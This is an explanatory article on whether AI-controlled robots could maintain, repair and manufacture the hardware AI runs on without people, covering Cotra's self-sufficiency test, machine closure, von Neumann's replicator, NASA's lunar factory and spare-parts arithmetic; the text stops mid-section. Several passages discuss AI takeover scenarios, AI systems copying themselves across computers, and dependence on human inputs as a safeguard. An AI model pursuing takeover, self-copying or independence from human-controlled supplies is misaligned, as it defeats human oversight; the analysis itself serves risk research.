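# Whether AI-controlled robots could repair and manufacture themselves: spare parts, supply chains and human labour

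## What it means for an AI system to sustain its own hardware

AI systems are software that runs on computer chips in data centres. The chips depend on cooling equipment, power stations, and the factories that make all of this hardware. People build, supply and repair these machines. Researchers who study the long-term future of AI ask whether AI-controlled robots could take over that work, so that the machines would last and multiply without people.

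If every person vanished tomorrow, the machines that run AI would need something else to maintain them. Their most urgent need would be electricity. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that AI systems draw their power from a grid whose plants people operate, and that many parts of that system can break and need replacements, which someone has to manufacture. Chips also wear out. AI Impacts estimates that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computation, lasts about five to seven years. Even a data centre that kept its power would therefore lose most of its computers within a decade unless something made new ones.

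### The physical chain behind AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, traced the main steps in making new chips in a January 2026 essay. Robots would have to dig high-purity quartz out of specialised mines. Refineries and wafer makers would turn the quartz into silicon and then into thin discs called wafers. Chip plants would etch circuits into the wafers using lithography machines, which print extremely fine patterns with light. The finished chips would then need giant buildings to hold them and new power sources to run them.

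Each step has its own supply chain. A lithography machine, an excavator and a power station's turbine all contain bearings, valves, motors or electronics from specialised component makers, who buy metals and plastics whose raw materials come from other mines and refineries.

The data centre is probably the most visible part of the chain. Fortune (2026) describes cooling towers that chill the building's circulating water, GPUs that cost $25,000 to $40,000 each, and a demand for power so large that developers place the sites near power plants. Construction can employ thousands of people for many months, but once running, a typical data centre supports fewer than 200 local jobs, according to the US Chamber of Commerce. That count excludes the people who run the power plant, make the replacement chips and mine the copper, without whom the data centre would also fail.

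Robots are the end product of this chain, and in a world without people they would also have to do the digging, carrying and assembly at every earlier stage. A chipmaker has already begun to use robots that contain its own products. The Chinese company UBTECH, which makes humanoid robots, has bought components from Texas Instruments, and according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, Texas Instruments has bought UBTECH's robots for its chip plants. MERICS describes UBTECH's partnerships with large technology firms as pilots and concept tests, so the exchange is still limited.

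It is hard to say where the supply chain for AI ends. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Clara Collier of Asterisk magazine said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Lee gave examples of the human work involved. Somebody climbs telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, somebody else moves through crawl spaces to connect them, and if a material comes from one mine in Chile, a worker has to be at that mine. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She would like to see a detailed map of the chain, showing which jobs people do and which jobs robots do, so that the figure could be more than a guess.

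### Cotra's definition and its test

Cotra's essay gives the clearest standard for success. She counts a set of AI systems and its physical infrastructure as self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". That infrastructure consists of the chips, the industry that produces and powers them, and robots that can build and maintain that industry.

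The word "indefinitely" makes this a demanding standard. Machines that ran for twenty years on stored parts would not meet it. Neither would machines that kept their numbers steady but could never add to them, because Cotra has in mind growth over many orders of magnitude, up to hard physical limits. To grow that much, the machines would have to find new sources of power and raw materials as the old ones ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps protect themselves against geomagnetic storms. She expects all this to require new science. In the conversation with Lee, she grants that this is a late milestone and that weaker ones will probably matter more for policy. These include how many people the machines still need, and whether those people must be experts or could follow an AI system's instructions through an earpiece.

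Whether an AI model passes depends on the model and also on which machines exist, and which of them AI systems can operate, on the day people disappear, so no laboratory test of the model could settle the question. Suppose AI systems had become good enough to build and maintain power plants by operating robots, but companies had left that work to people. If everyone then died, Cotra writes, the AI systems might struggle to build and deploy the robots they needed to maintain the grid, though they might find a creative solution. The same software would pass in a world with more robots already at work.

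Cotra sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage of her definition. She expects AI companies, chip plants and the makers of chip equipment to race to automate as soon as AI can do the work, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Lee has seen deployment take longer. Six years before their conversation, he visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that repair work and thin profit margins are the reasons. A lunch delivery earns far less than an AI chip, so the case is weak evidence about how quickly chip plants would automate. But it shows that a machine can work well years before it is widely used, and much of the disagreement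 over when self-sufficient AI could arrive is about how long that delay would be.

Self-maintenance matters for catastrophic risk because, as Cotra points out, AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would also bring about their own end. But dependence on people doesn't guarantee safety, because she also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work.

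In a later 2026 essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra added a way to measure how close machines are to sustaining themselves. The measure is how far the output of a major sector of the economy would fall if people did none of the work. The fall would be 100% today, as it would have been throughout history. Tractors and combine harvesters multiply what a farmer can produce, but without farmers they would sit idle and everyone would starve. "Adequacy" is Cotra's term for the first point at which the loss is smaller than 100%, when machines can just barely keep the sector running by themselves. For AI, the relevant sector is what she calls AI production, which covers everything that goes into producing and running AI systems, including chip plants, equipment makers and power plants.

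A highly automated system can therefore still depend completely on people. Lee describes robots fixed to a factory floor that can do 90% of a task if a person sets the box of parts down next to them. Without that person, they produce nothing. Adequacy also falls short of self-sufficiency. If GPUs last five to seven years, a machine economy has to replace between a seventh and a fifth of them each year to maintain its stock. An economy that could replace only half that many would pass Cotra's adequacy threshold but would still be shrinking.

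### Five levels of self-maintenance

Headlines about robots that "build themselves" or "never stop" describe very different achievements, which are easier to compare when sorted by what people still have to provide.

| Level | What the machines do by themselves | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended running | Work and recharge for a while | Repairs and everything below |
| Repair with supplied parts | Find a fault and replace the broken part | New machines and all spare parts |
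| Assembly from supplied parts | Put together complete copies of themselves | Every component |
| Making the parts | Produce motors, bearings, batteries and chips | Refined materials and energy |
| Growth from raw materials | Mine, refine, generate power and build more factories | Nothing |

Only growth from raw materials passes Cotra's test. The other levels still need people somewhere in the chain, though each successive level places them further from the finished machine. Real systems will also straddle the levels, since a factory might make its own brackets but import its chips. Engineers call the share of its own needs that a set of machines can supply "closure". *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), a paper about machine industry in space, describes such a mixed path. Early operations would import precision components, specialised tools and replacement parts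 from Earth, and later ones would increasingly make their own. For most of that period, their growth might depend strongly on cooperation with Earth's economy.

The table ranks the levels by supply, but their order of difficulty may be different. Robots might well be able to assemble new robots before they can repair old ones, because an assembly line repeats one sequence with identical parts, while a repairer faces a new fault each time, often in a dirty or bent machine.

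A robot that swaps its own battery belongs at the level of unattended running. UBTECH advertises its Walker S2 as the first humanoid robot to do this, in under three minutes. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026), a Russian-language report, explains that the robot has two batteries and runs on one while it exchanges the other at a charging station. Nobody has to come and change the battery, and the robot avoids a long wait for it to charge. But the swap only resupplies the robot with energy, and MixNews notes that the machine still needs maintenance and repair. Much the same arm movement would count as repair if the robot recognised that a battery had worn out and fitted a new one from a store, though somebody would still have to make the new battery.

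UBTECH also has the best-known example of robots that carry parts to human assemblers. In September 2026 it opened a factory in the Chinese city of Liuzhou, designed to make 10,000 humanoid robots a year. Global Times' *Robots building robots* reports that the company's robots load, stack and move materials there. Final assembly relies on other equipment, including robot arms designed to work beside people and lifting devices for heavy parts. According to *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, special-purpose machines and human workers still do much of the precision assembly. MixNews reports that UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its own robots do.

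On that evidence, the Liuzhou factory has not reached assembly from supplied parts. Its robots have taken over the carrying, but the process still needs people. NASA's *Humanoid Robots Assist Assembly Lines* (2026) describes similar work elsewhere by Apollo, a humanoid from the Texas company Apptronik that can move boxes from shelves to pallets and is helping people build Mercedes-Benz cars. *BotQ*, the American company Figure's announcement of its own robot factory, describes a more ambitious plan for its humanoids to assemble key components as well as carry goods between stations.

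Even if Figure's plan succeeded and robots did every job in the factory, the factory would still only assemble parts from suppliers. Sözcü lists batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings and sensors among the parts available from China's supplier network. Pang Jianxin, a vice president of UBTECH, told Global Times that mass-producing complex components without that network would be extremely difficult unless the company gave up its cost advantages entirely.

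A data centre with a full store of spares is harder to classify, because it still needs technicians to fetch and fit the parts. Without them, the servers would fail one after another despite the stock. If robots could diagnose a dead server and replace the faulty part, the data centre would reach repair with supplied parts for as long as the stock lasted. On AI Impacts' estimate of chip life, one complete spare set of GPUs would extend the site's life to perhaps ten to fourteen years, provided that the chips did not deteriorate in storage. The store would also have to hold parts for the robots, and the site would still depend on outside electricity from power plants and lines whose own parts can break.

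### Copying software and making machines

An AI system that copies itself to other computers uses machines that already exist, which is different from sustaining its own hardware. Copying protects the software against a fire or a power cut at one site, but if nobody makes new chips, every copy depends on the same ageing stock of hardware. Cotra expects a self-sufficient population of AI systems to grow at first by software alone, as they condense themselves into smaller models or make their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the chips they have. Those gains would eventually run out, and further growth would need more mines, chip plants and power. Robots face that limit from the start. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) draw the same contrast between software, which can spread by copying, and robots,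 whose numbers depend on factories and supplies of components.

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, uses the term "self-sustaining technologies" for what an AI system would need to maintain and develop the hardware it runs on. He lists 21 of them in five groups. Seven concern the hardware itself, including self-diagnosis, repair, the supply of spare parts and self-replication. Self-replication here means that a machine makes new hardware equivalent to itself and then installs working software on it. Three technologies concern energy and materials, and two concern recognition and sensing. Of the remaining two groups, one covers learning and the other covers communication and ethics, which he includes because many AI systems would have to work together.

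Yamakawa also asked chatbots to rate how hard each technology would be to achieve. They scored every item from 1 (solvable within a few years) to 5 (possibly more than a century away) under four conditions, ranging from full human help to no human help in space. In four of the five runs, the scores rose as human help fell, and self-replication and resource acquisition were among the hardest items. In the fifth, a second run with Google's Gemini, the order reversed, and space without people was rated the easiest setting. Yamakawa warns against placing much trust in the ratings, and they deserve almost no trust as forecasts, since the two Gemini runs disagreed even about whether human help makes the task easier. Although ChatGPT wrote its first draft, the list of technologies is more useful than the scores because it includes needs that are easy to overlook, such as predicting when a part will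 fail and keeping weather and animals out of the equipment.

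## Closure: how much of itself a set of machines can make

Cotra's test requires a set of machines to grow from raw materials, so the set must be able to copy every machine in it. Many people have doubted that any machine could do this. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) lists the usual objections. One is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. An assembly line can make a car, for example, but no number of cars can make an assembly line. Another is that a machine would need a complete description of itself to make a copy. Since the description would be part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever.

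### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann answered both objections in the late 1940s and 1950s. Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues divide his self-replicating machine into four parts in *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025). A constructor, which can be pictured as a robotic arm, builds whatever its instructions specify. A copier duplicates instructions. A controller, which is a computer, reads the instructions and directs the other two. The fourth part is a stored description of how to build the other three.

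Von Neumann imagined this machine in a "sea" of spare parts, where it would reproduce in four steps:

1. The controller reads the description. The constructor picks up a part, checks whether it is the right one, and throws it back if it isn't.
2. The constructor joins the right parts together until it has built a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine's memory is still empty.
3. The copier duplicates the description and puts the duplicate into the new machine's memory.
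4. The old machine switches the new one on.

The machine follows the description as a set of instructions in the first two steps, then copies its symbols in the third without acting on what they mean. This is how von Neumann avoided the endless series of descriptions. The description has to cover only the other three parts, because the copier duplicates the description itself. If the machine only followed the description, its offspring would have no instructions and could not reproduce, and if it only copied the description, there would be no new machine to use the copy.

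The constructor builds whatever the instructions specify, including a machine as complex as itself, so the objection about cars and assembly lines fails too. Living cells work the same way. They read their DNA to make proteins and separately copy it for the new cell. Von Neumann worked out this logic before biologists discovered it in cells.

Von Neumann gave a rigorous version of the argument for an imaginary grid of squares, in which each square has 29 states and changes according to its neighbours. He described the physical machine only informally, and assumed that its parts would be supplied ready-made. He knew that this assumption could make the problem trivial. NASA's team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. Von Neumann's scheme shows that machines can copy themselves if they have the parts, but it does not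 show that they could make those parts.

### Matter, energy, parts and information

Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a paper based on the NASA study, set three closure requirements for a system that copies itself. Matter closure means that it can process materials in every way its own construction requires. Energy closure means that it can generate enough power, in the right form. Information closure means that it can control all the work, so a factory that relies on remote human operators lacks it. A factory has parts closure, which is one component of matter closure, if it could make every part of every machine it contains.

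A closed system in this sense still takes in sunlight and ore, but it collects them without help. Its machines can reproduce as a group even if none can copy itself. For example, a lathe, a furnace and a robot might together build another of each, though a lathe alone cannot build a lathe. Gitik's *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (2018) expresses this with a function G, where G(M, R) is the set of machines that a set of machines M can make from a set of resources R. M is self-replicating if G(M, R) = M for some R. A "seed" is a smaller group of machines that can make the whole set, perhaps in several stages.

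Making every kind of part is different from making enough of each. Freitas and Zachary distinguish three tests:

- Qualitative closure: can the system make every kind of part?
- Quantitative closure: can it make enough of each?
- Throughput closure: can it make them fast enough?

A factory that can make ball bearings passes the first test for that part. If a full copy of the factory needs 10,000 bearings and it has only enough steel for 4,000, it fails the second. If it has enough steel but needs five years to make the bearings, and its machines wear out in three, it fails the third.

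Adding a machine to make a missing part can also add new parts to the list of what must be made. A factory that cannot make bearings needs a bearing grinder, and the grinder has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary point out that the list stops growing only if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. If the average is 0.5, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 and stops. If it is 0.9, the list grows to 10,000, and at 1 or more it never stops growing. The list for the world economy must be finite, since existing machines already make all the machines there are, but people do much of the work. Freitas and Zachary wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

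### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, NASA's team designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. Rockets would deliver a 100-tonne seed, which robots would unpack into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots would melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs, and mining robots would dig more soil from a pit around the edge. Inside, one section would extract chemical elements, another would turn them into parts, and a third would assemble the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts. The factory was supposed to make another 100 tonnes of its own components in a year.

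Both figures were partly assumptions. The team chose 100 tonnes largely because NASA could plausibly launch that much, and it picked one year as a trial value. Engineers have since proposed much smaller seeds, including one of 10 tonnes in Ellery's *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024).

The team's method for finding gaps starts with a draft design. The designers check whether the factory can make or obtain every machine, subassembly, part, material and mineral the design requires, in sufficient quantity and fast enough. They check transport, inspection, storage, repair, computing and energy in the same way. Where the factory falls short, they add a machine, change the design or allow more time. Then they repeat the checks, because a new machine has its own requirements. Once no gaps remain, they remove any unnecessary machines. The team considered this method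 workable in theory but cumbersome.

The team never completed the process for the factory's parts. In *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, it estimated that a full list and analysis would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system, so it offered a plausibility argument instead. If an average part weighed 0.1 kilograms, the seed would contain about a million parts, of perhaps a thousand kinds. Four processes could probably make most of them: plaster casting, extrusion, laser machining and depositing metal vapour in thin sheets. To shape moulds for a million parts in a year, a casting robot would have to finish 100 every 52 minutes, or about one every half minute. That would take 99% of the year, leaving almost no time for breakdowns. The appendix excludes electronics, which the team treated separately.

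The team did calculate closure for raw materials. For each chemical element, it worked out an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil that the factory must process for each kilogram of new machinery:

R = O ÷ (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of the element that the factory recovers. If an element makes up 1% of the machinery but only 0.1% of the soil, and the factory recovers 93% of it, then R is about 11. The same soil can supply several elements in turn, so the element with the highest R determines how much soil the factory needs. The team compared three possible recipes for the machinery.

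| Recipe for the machinery | Number of elements | Soil per kg of machinery for full closure | Soil for a 100-tonne copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's lunar design | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tonnes |
| Simplified mix of US non-fuel materials | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,100 tonnes |
| Detailed mix of US industrial materials | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,400 tonnes |

With all three recipes, the factory could reach 90% closure by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. Nearly all the digging needed for full closure would go toward the last 10%, because some elements are very rare in lunar soil. Full closure would take less digging on Earth, where ores concentrate rare elements, but the machines would have to work many separate mines.

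The team therefore suggested it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% closure and import the rest. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had put achievable closure at 90–96%, but for factories that made particular products rather than copies of themselves. Engineers call the remaining 4–10% "vitamin parts", because the system needs them in small amounts and cannot make them. NASA's examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Later designs divide the work similarly. In *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023), robots make frames for new robots from asteroid material and fit them with electronics and actuators (the devices that move a robot) from a supply brought at the start.

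### Why the last few per cent matter

A system that imports 4% of its new mass needs few imports at first, but the tonnage rises as the system grows. If a 100-tonne system doubles in mass every year, ignoring the replacement of worn-out machines, it adds 100 tonnes in year one and imports 4 of them. Each imported tonne therefore yields 25 tonnes of machinery. That ratio stays the same, but in year ten the system adds 51,200 tonnes and needs about 2,050 tonnes of imports.

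A stockpile would not help for long, because each year's imports exceed those of all the previous years combined. By the end of year ten the system has imported 4,092 tonnes, and in year eleven alone it needs 4,096. If suppliers can deliver at most 100 tonnes a year, the system reaches that limit in year six. From then on it stops doubling and can add at most 2,500 tonnes a year, however much ore and power it has.

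Making three-quarters of the vitamin parts at home would delay the problem by only two years. The system would then import 1% of its new mass, which comes to 512 tonnes in year ten, the same amount the original system needed in year eight. Percentages of mass also understate the dependence, since a robot without its chips and bearings is 96% complete by weight but cannot work. A system with 96% closure would therefore fail Cotra's test, because without deliveries it could grow only until its store of vitamin parts ran out.

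Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) modelled the same problem for the Moon in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. Their starting equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes, including about 390 kilograms (5%) of electronics. Even so, they found that if the lunar industry never made its own computer chips, the mass of chips launched from Earth would grow exponentially, and supplying them would become too expensive within a few decades.

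One proposal is to begin with machines that cannot copy themselves and improve them over six generations. The first machines, built on Earth, would make cruder ones from poor lunar alloys. The cruder machines would weigh two and a half times as much for the same work but would be good enough to make better successors. People on Earth would operate the robots at first and gradually hand over control. The industry would make 90% of its own electronics in the third generation, then 95%, 99% and finally 100%.

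Metzger and colleagues modelled this plan at two speeds. When the machines built as fast as possible, the plan needed 41 tonnes from Earth and ended with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 humanoid robots. When they worked at half that rate, it needed only 12 tonnes from Earth, because the industry stayed near 100 tonnes until it had almost reached full closure. It ended with just 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots.

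The model doesn't show that full closure is achievable, because its designers entered the rising percentages as targets. They expected that, after another couple of decades of progress, robots would build chipmaking machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. They also needed 3D printers faster than commercial machines, which printed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At that speed, one generation could take ten years to make the next, with equipment failing in the meantime. The main runs assume 0.5 kilograms an hour, and the team suggested casting parts in moulds to go faster. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) describes the model as idealised and recommends building up the industry next to a human outpost.

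### What laboratories have built

Existing machines are much further from closure than the lunar designs. The best known is RepRap, a 3D printer whose designers published its plans for anyone to use. It prints its own plastic parts. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, listed what it cannot print: the metal rods that stiffen the frame, the joints between parts, the motors, the electronics and the sensors. People supply those parts and the plastic, and they assemble the printer because it cannot assemble itself.

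Ellery has concentrated on the motor because he sees lathes, pumps, excavators and printers as different arrangements of motors. If a printer could make motors, it would be much closer to making other machines. The work has taken longer than he expected. In an earlier interview with Space.com, published as *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, he thought he was a few months away from a fully working printed motor. In 2025 Ellery and colleagues reported one that ran, but poorly. They made the rotor from a plastic filament containing iron particles, printed the magnets from powder, and built up the coils from layers of copper. They could not pack the coils tightly enough, which weakened the motor. The team bought the filament, used several printing processes and assembled the motor by hand.

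A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has since removed most of the handwork. Cañada, Bigelow and Velásquez-García (2026), in *Fully 3D-Printed electric motor manufactured via multi-modal, multi-material extrusion*, describe a printer that uses several materials to make all the critical parts of a motor. According to *3D-printing platform rapidly produces complex electric machines*, an announcement from MIT's electrical engineering department, printing the motor took about three hours and used about 50 cents' worth of material. Afterwards the researchers only had to magnetise the magnets. The motor produces motion in a straight line, and the group has yet to print a rotary motor, the kind that turns wheels and most robot joints. People also supplied the prepared printing materials and the printer, which is far more complicated than the motor.

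Electronics are even harder to make. Ellery ruled out including a modern chip factory in a self-copying system, because it would cost around 10 billion and use about 30 complex processes. He considered simpler computers instead, including ones made from vacuum tubes. These might suit a lunar excavator, but they could not run an AI system that needs millions of advanced chips. Designers can usually improve closure by choosing simpler parts, but they cannot simplify an AI system's own hardware very far.

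Other researchers have studied assembly from finished modules. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, built bar-shaped robots called Truss Links, each 28 centimetres long, with magnets at both ends. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. The triangle then attached itself to the star, and the combined shape crawled off a ledge and folded into a pyramid. The pyramid picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a slope. In another test, a robot dropped a dead link and replaced it with one it found.

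These robots grow and repair themselves, but they depend on something like von Neumann's sea of parts. People made every link, including its motor, electronics and charged battery. The researchers also placed the ledge and an obstacle where the robot needed them, and an operator controlled the links from a keyboard in every physical experiment. The robots therefore have neither parts closure nor information closure. They do show that machines can rebuild their bodies from standard modules, which would make repair easier for any machine with a supply of those modules.

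### What a living cell shows

Unlike any of these machines, a bacterium can take in nutrients and make another bacterium, including the molecular machinery that reads and copies its DNA. In *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, Chirikjian (2022) proposes comparing bacteria and robots by their "degree of self-replication", which is the complexity of the whole system divided by the complexity of its most complicated input. He suggests that a bacterium might score in the millions, while artificial replicators so far might score in the tens or hundreds. If each Truss Link counts as one unit, the seven-link robot would score seven.

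Chirikjian adds that a cell's inputs, such as amino acids, sugars and fats, are complex molecules, many of them made by other organisms. But some bacteria can build all their amino acids from one sugar and a few mineral salts, and photosynthetic microbes need only light, air, water and minerals. So full closure of matter, energy and information is physically possible, and it doesn't require a system the size of an industrial economy.

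Cells achieve closure with very little variety. They make their proteins from about 20 amino acids, all by the same basic process. Ellery concluded that machines, too, can achieve closure only by using fewer kinds of materials, parts and manufacturing processes. NASA's factory, with its thousand kinds of parts and separate electronics plant, was drastically simpler than ordinary industry but still far more varied than a cell's basic chemistry.

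This is why some people take seriously a biological or microscopic route to self-sufficient AI. AI systems would design organisms or tiny machines that copy themselves and then build whatever the AI systems need, without most of today's factories. Viruses offer some support for the idea, because a virus inserts its instructions into a cell and the cell's machinery then makes more viruses. Like von Neumann's constructor, that machinery can build something other than a copy of itself when given different instructions.

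Cells make proteins, and with them wood, bone and shell, but no known organism makes a GPU, a turbine or a high-voltage cable. Cells do build one kind of powerful computer, the brain, and NASA's team described humans as the most compact general-purpose self-replicating systems known for certain. For AI systems to reproduce biologically, however, they would have to run on living tissue, or organisms would have to make chips, and the existence of bacteria does not show that either is feasible.

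Artificial replicators that worked directly with metal and silicon would avoid the limits of biology. Metzger and colleagues considered starting their lunar industry with a nanotechnological equivalent of single-celled life, but rejected the idea because no such technology existed. Von Neumann's scheme begins with a working machine and a correct description, so someone would still have to write the first description and build the first replicator, probably in laboratories that people staff and supply.

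If engineers ever build such replicators, they might leave closure incomplete on purpose. Chirikjian considers it safer for a self-copying system to depend on some input it cannot make, because whoever controls that input can stop the copying. The vitamin parts that limit a lunar factory would then be a safeguard, as long as the replicators had no other way to get them.

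## Repair and spare parts: how long machines can keep each other running

Machines that cannot make all their own parts can still run for a time without people, if robots repair them with stored spares. How long they last depends on how often they break down, how much work each repair takes and how many spares there are.

### The arithmetic of repair

Engineers measure reliability by the mean time between failures, the average number of hours a machine operates before it breaks down. Call this M. Let R be the hours of work in one repair. Let D be the total hours that the machine is out of action after a breakdown, including any wait for a diagnosis, a free repairer or a part. Then:

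Availability = M ÷ (M + D)

Repair load = R ÷ M

Availability is the share of time a machine is working. Repair load is the number of hours of repair it needs per hour of operation.

If robots repair one another and each repair takes R hours of work, a robot that works M hours between breakdowns can repair M ÷ R others in that time. This number must be greater than one, or broken robots will pile up until none are left working. The repair load, R ÷ M, must therefore stay below one. The fleet's remaining working hours are its surplus, which has to cover all other work, including work on servers, power lines and the factories that make spare parts.

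If a robot works round the clock, fails once a week and needs eight hours of repair, its repair load is 8 hours out of 168, or about 5%. A fleet of such robots loses roughly another 5% of its time because broken robots sit idle while others repair them. That leaves about 91% for other work, and each robot can repair 21 others before it next breaks down. Even if each repair took ten times as long, or 80 hours, the fleet could keep itself running and have about a third of its time left for other work.

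Breakdowns that the robots cannot repair are more dangerous to a fleet than slow repairs. If they cannot repair one breakdown in a hundred, and each robot breaks down weekly, the fleet loses about 40% of its robots in a year. If each robot broke down only once every 1,000 hours, the fleet would lose about 8%.

In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimates how much work robots would need to do to maintain a data centre in orbit without a crew. The design supplies one megawatt to 200 replaceable cartridges of computer chips. He assumes that about 70 parts fail at random each year, including 24 of the cartridges. Replacing the failed parts would take 87 to 172 hours of robot work, at most 5% of the 3,500 hours he expects one robot to work in a year. Planned replacement of ageing and outdated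 hardware, inspections and other upkeep raise the total to between 560 and 700 hours, at most a fifth of one robot's time.

Supplying the parts is a much bigger burden than the labour. Rockets would have to bring 5.3 to 9 tonnes of replacements, supplies and packaging every year to a facility that weighs 50 to 75 tonnes. All these figures are design assumptions, and Turyshev expects that experience in orbit could change them considerably. But even if the work took several times more labour than he estimates, one robot could still do it.

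Turyshev wants three or four robots for the first megawatt, partly because a lone robot that broke down would have nothing to repair it. Mobile robots would carry parts to fixed arms, and the fixed arms could repair the mobile robots. If each of four robots is available 95% of the time and any two are enough for an emergency, the system can respond 99.95% of the time. He calls this calculation optimistic, because the robots might share software, tools or a power supply, and one fault could then stop them all.

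Turyshev's data centre needs about 400 standard operations a year for each megawatt, and he wants no more than one in a thousand to need outside help after the robots have tried again with other tools. At that rate, a 1,000-megawatt data centre would still need outside help about 400 times a year. Engineers would have to run about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Turyshev considers it speculative that robots could repair bent structures or route loose cables entirely by themselves, and his design leaves room for remote operators and visiting crews.

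### When the spares run out

A fleet can have plenty of labour and still fail because it runs out of parts. Suppose that 10,000 robots each break down once every 1,000 hours, and every breakdown uses up one joint actuator. The fleet then uses ten actuators an hour, so a store of 50,000 lasts 5,000 hours, or about seven months. In general, the store lasts S × M ÷ N hours, where S is the number of spares, M is the number of hours between breakdowns for each robot, and N is the number of robots.

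If each repair takes eight hours, the fleet spends less than 1% of its working time on repairs. It still runs out of parts, and extra labour helps only if the robots can use it to make actuators.

They could, however, take working actuators from broken robots, which is called cannibalisation. If each robot has 30 actuators and a breakdown destroys only one, the other 29 can be reused, so the fleet shrinks by one robot for every 30 breakdowns. The table shows how many of the 10,000 robots would still work after the spares ran out.

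| Time since the last spare | Working robots without cannibalisation | Working robots with cannibalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,800 | 9,800 |
| 1 year | 2 | 7,500 |
| 5 years | 0 | 2,300 |
| 10 years | 0 | 500 |

If some machines are cannibalised to repair others, the fleet declines over years instead of collapsing within weeks, but the number of working actuators still falls with every breakdown. Salvaging common parts from cars and appliances would increase the supply of spares, but it would still be finite.

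The table also overstates how much cannibalisation helps, because it assumes that only actuators fail and that they fail at random. Some parts wear out with age. If all the robots' batteries wore out at about the same time, swapping them between robots would help very little. Turyshev therefore recommends staggering the ages and production batches of parts.

He expects cannibalisation to begin early in orbit, because robots need little equipment to take motors, sensors and connectors out of failed units. Recycling the metal would make sense only with hundreds of tonnes of scrap a year and an orbital factory to use it. Machines with very low closure can therefore cannibalise failed units, but recycling requires some manufacturing to be in place.

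A normal store of spares is only meant to last until the next delivery. With 24 cartridges failing each year and six months between deliveries, Turyshev expects 12 failures per delivery. He stocks 21, because chance will sometimes produce a bad half-year:

12 + 2.33 × √12 ≈ 20.1, rounded up to 21

The factor of 2.33 gives roughly a 99% chance that the cartridges last until new ones arrive. If deliveries stopped for good, the 21 cartridges would last less than eleven months on average, and they could run out much sooner if one production batch were faulty.

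### Lee's argument about repair

Repair is one of Timothy B. Lee's main reasons for doubting that humanoid robots will soon replace people. In his conversation with Cotra, he imagined a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week's work because a motor in its elbow has worn down. He argued that such a robot would not be economically viable, however well it did its job. He said a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas the human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger.

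Lee's example is worse than the weekly breakdown in the first illustration because his robot has to return to the factory for repair. If the round trip took two weeks, the robot would be available only a third of the time, and its owner would need three robots to keep one at work. Replacing the elbow on site in eight hours would avoid most of that downtime, though each robot would still use 52 elbow motors a year. The argument is therefore strongest against robots that only their makers can repair. Joints are a weak point, since the forearm was the part that failed most often on Figure's humanoid in a car plant, but a company can redesign a joint to last longer or come off more easily.

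Lee conceded that if AI systems needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, they could get by with robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. He doesn't expect a thousand to be enough, because he thinks a society run by AI would need tens of millions. If each breakdown used up one elbow motor, a stock of a million motors would last a thousand such robots about 19 years, but ten million robots would use it up in 17 hours.

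Poor repairability might not stop AI systems that were trying to survive, because they would not need their robots to be cheaper than human workers. It could still limit how many robots existed by the time AI systems were in that position, because companies decide how many are built, and they will not buy millions of machines that spend most of their time being repaired.

### What would stop first

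If people disappeared today and left the power stations, the grid and the data centres running, the electricity supply would probably fail first. This is a rough inference from how the equipment works, since nobody has tried it.

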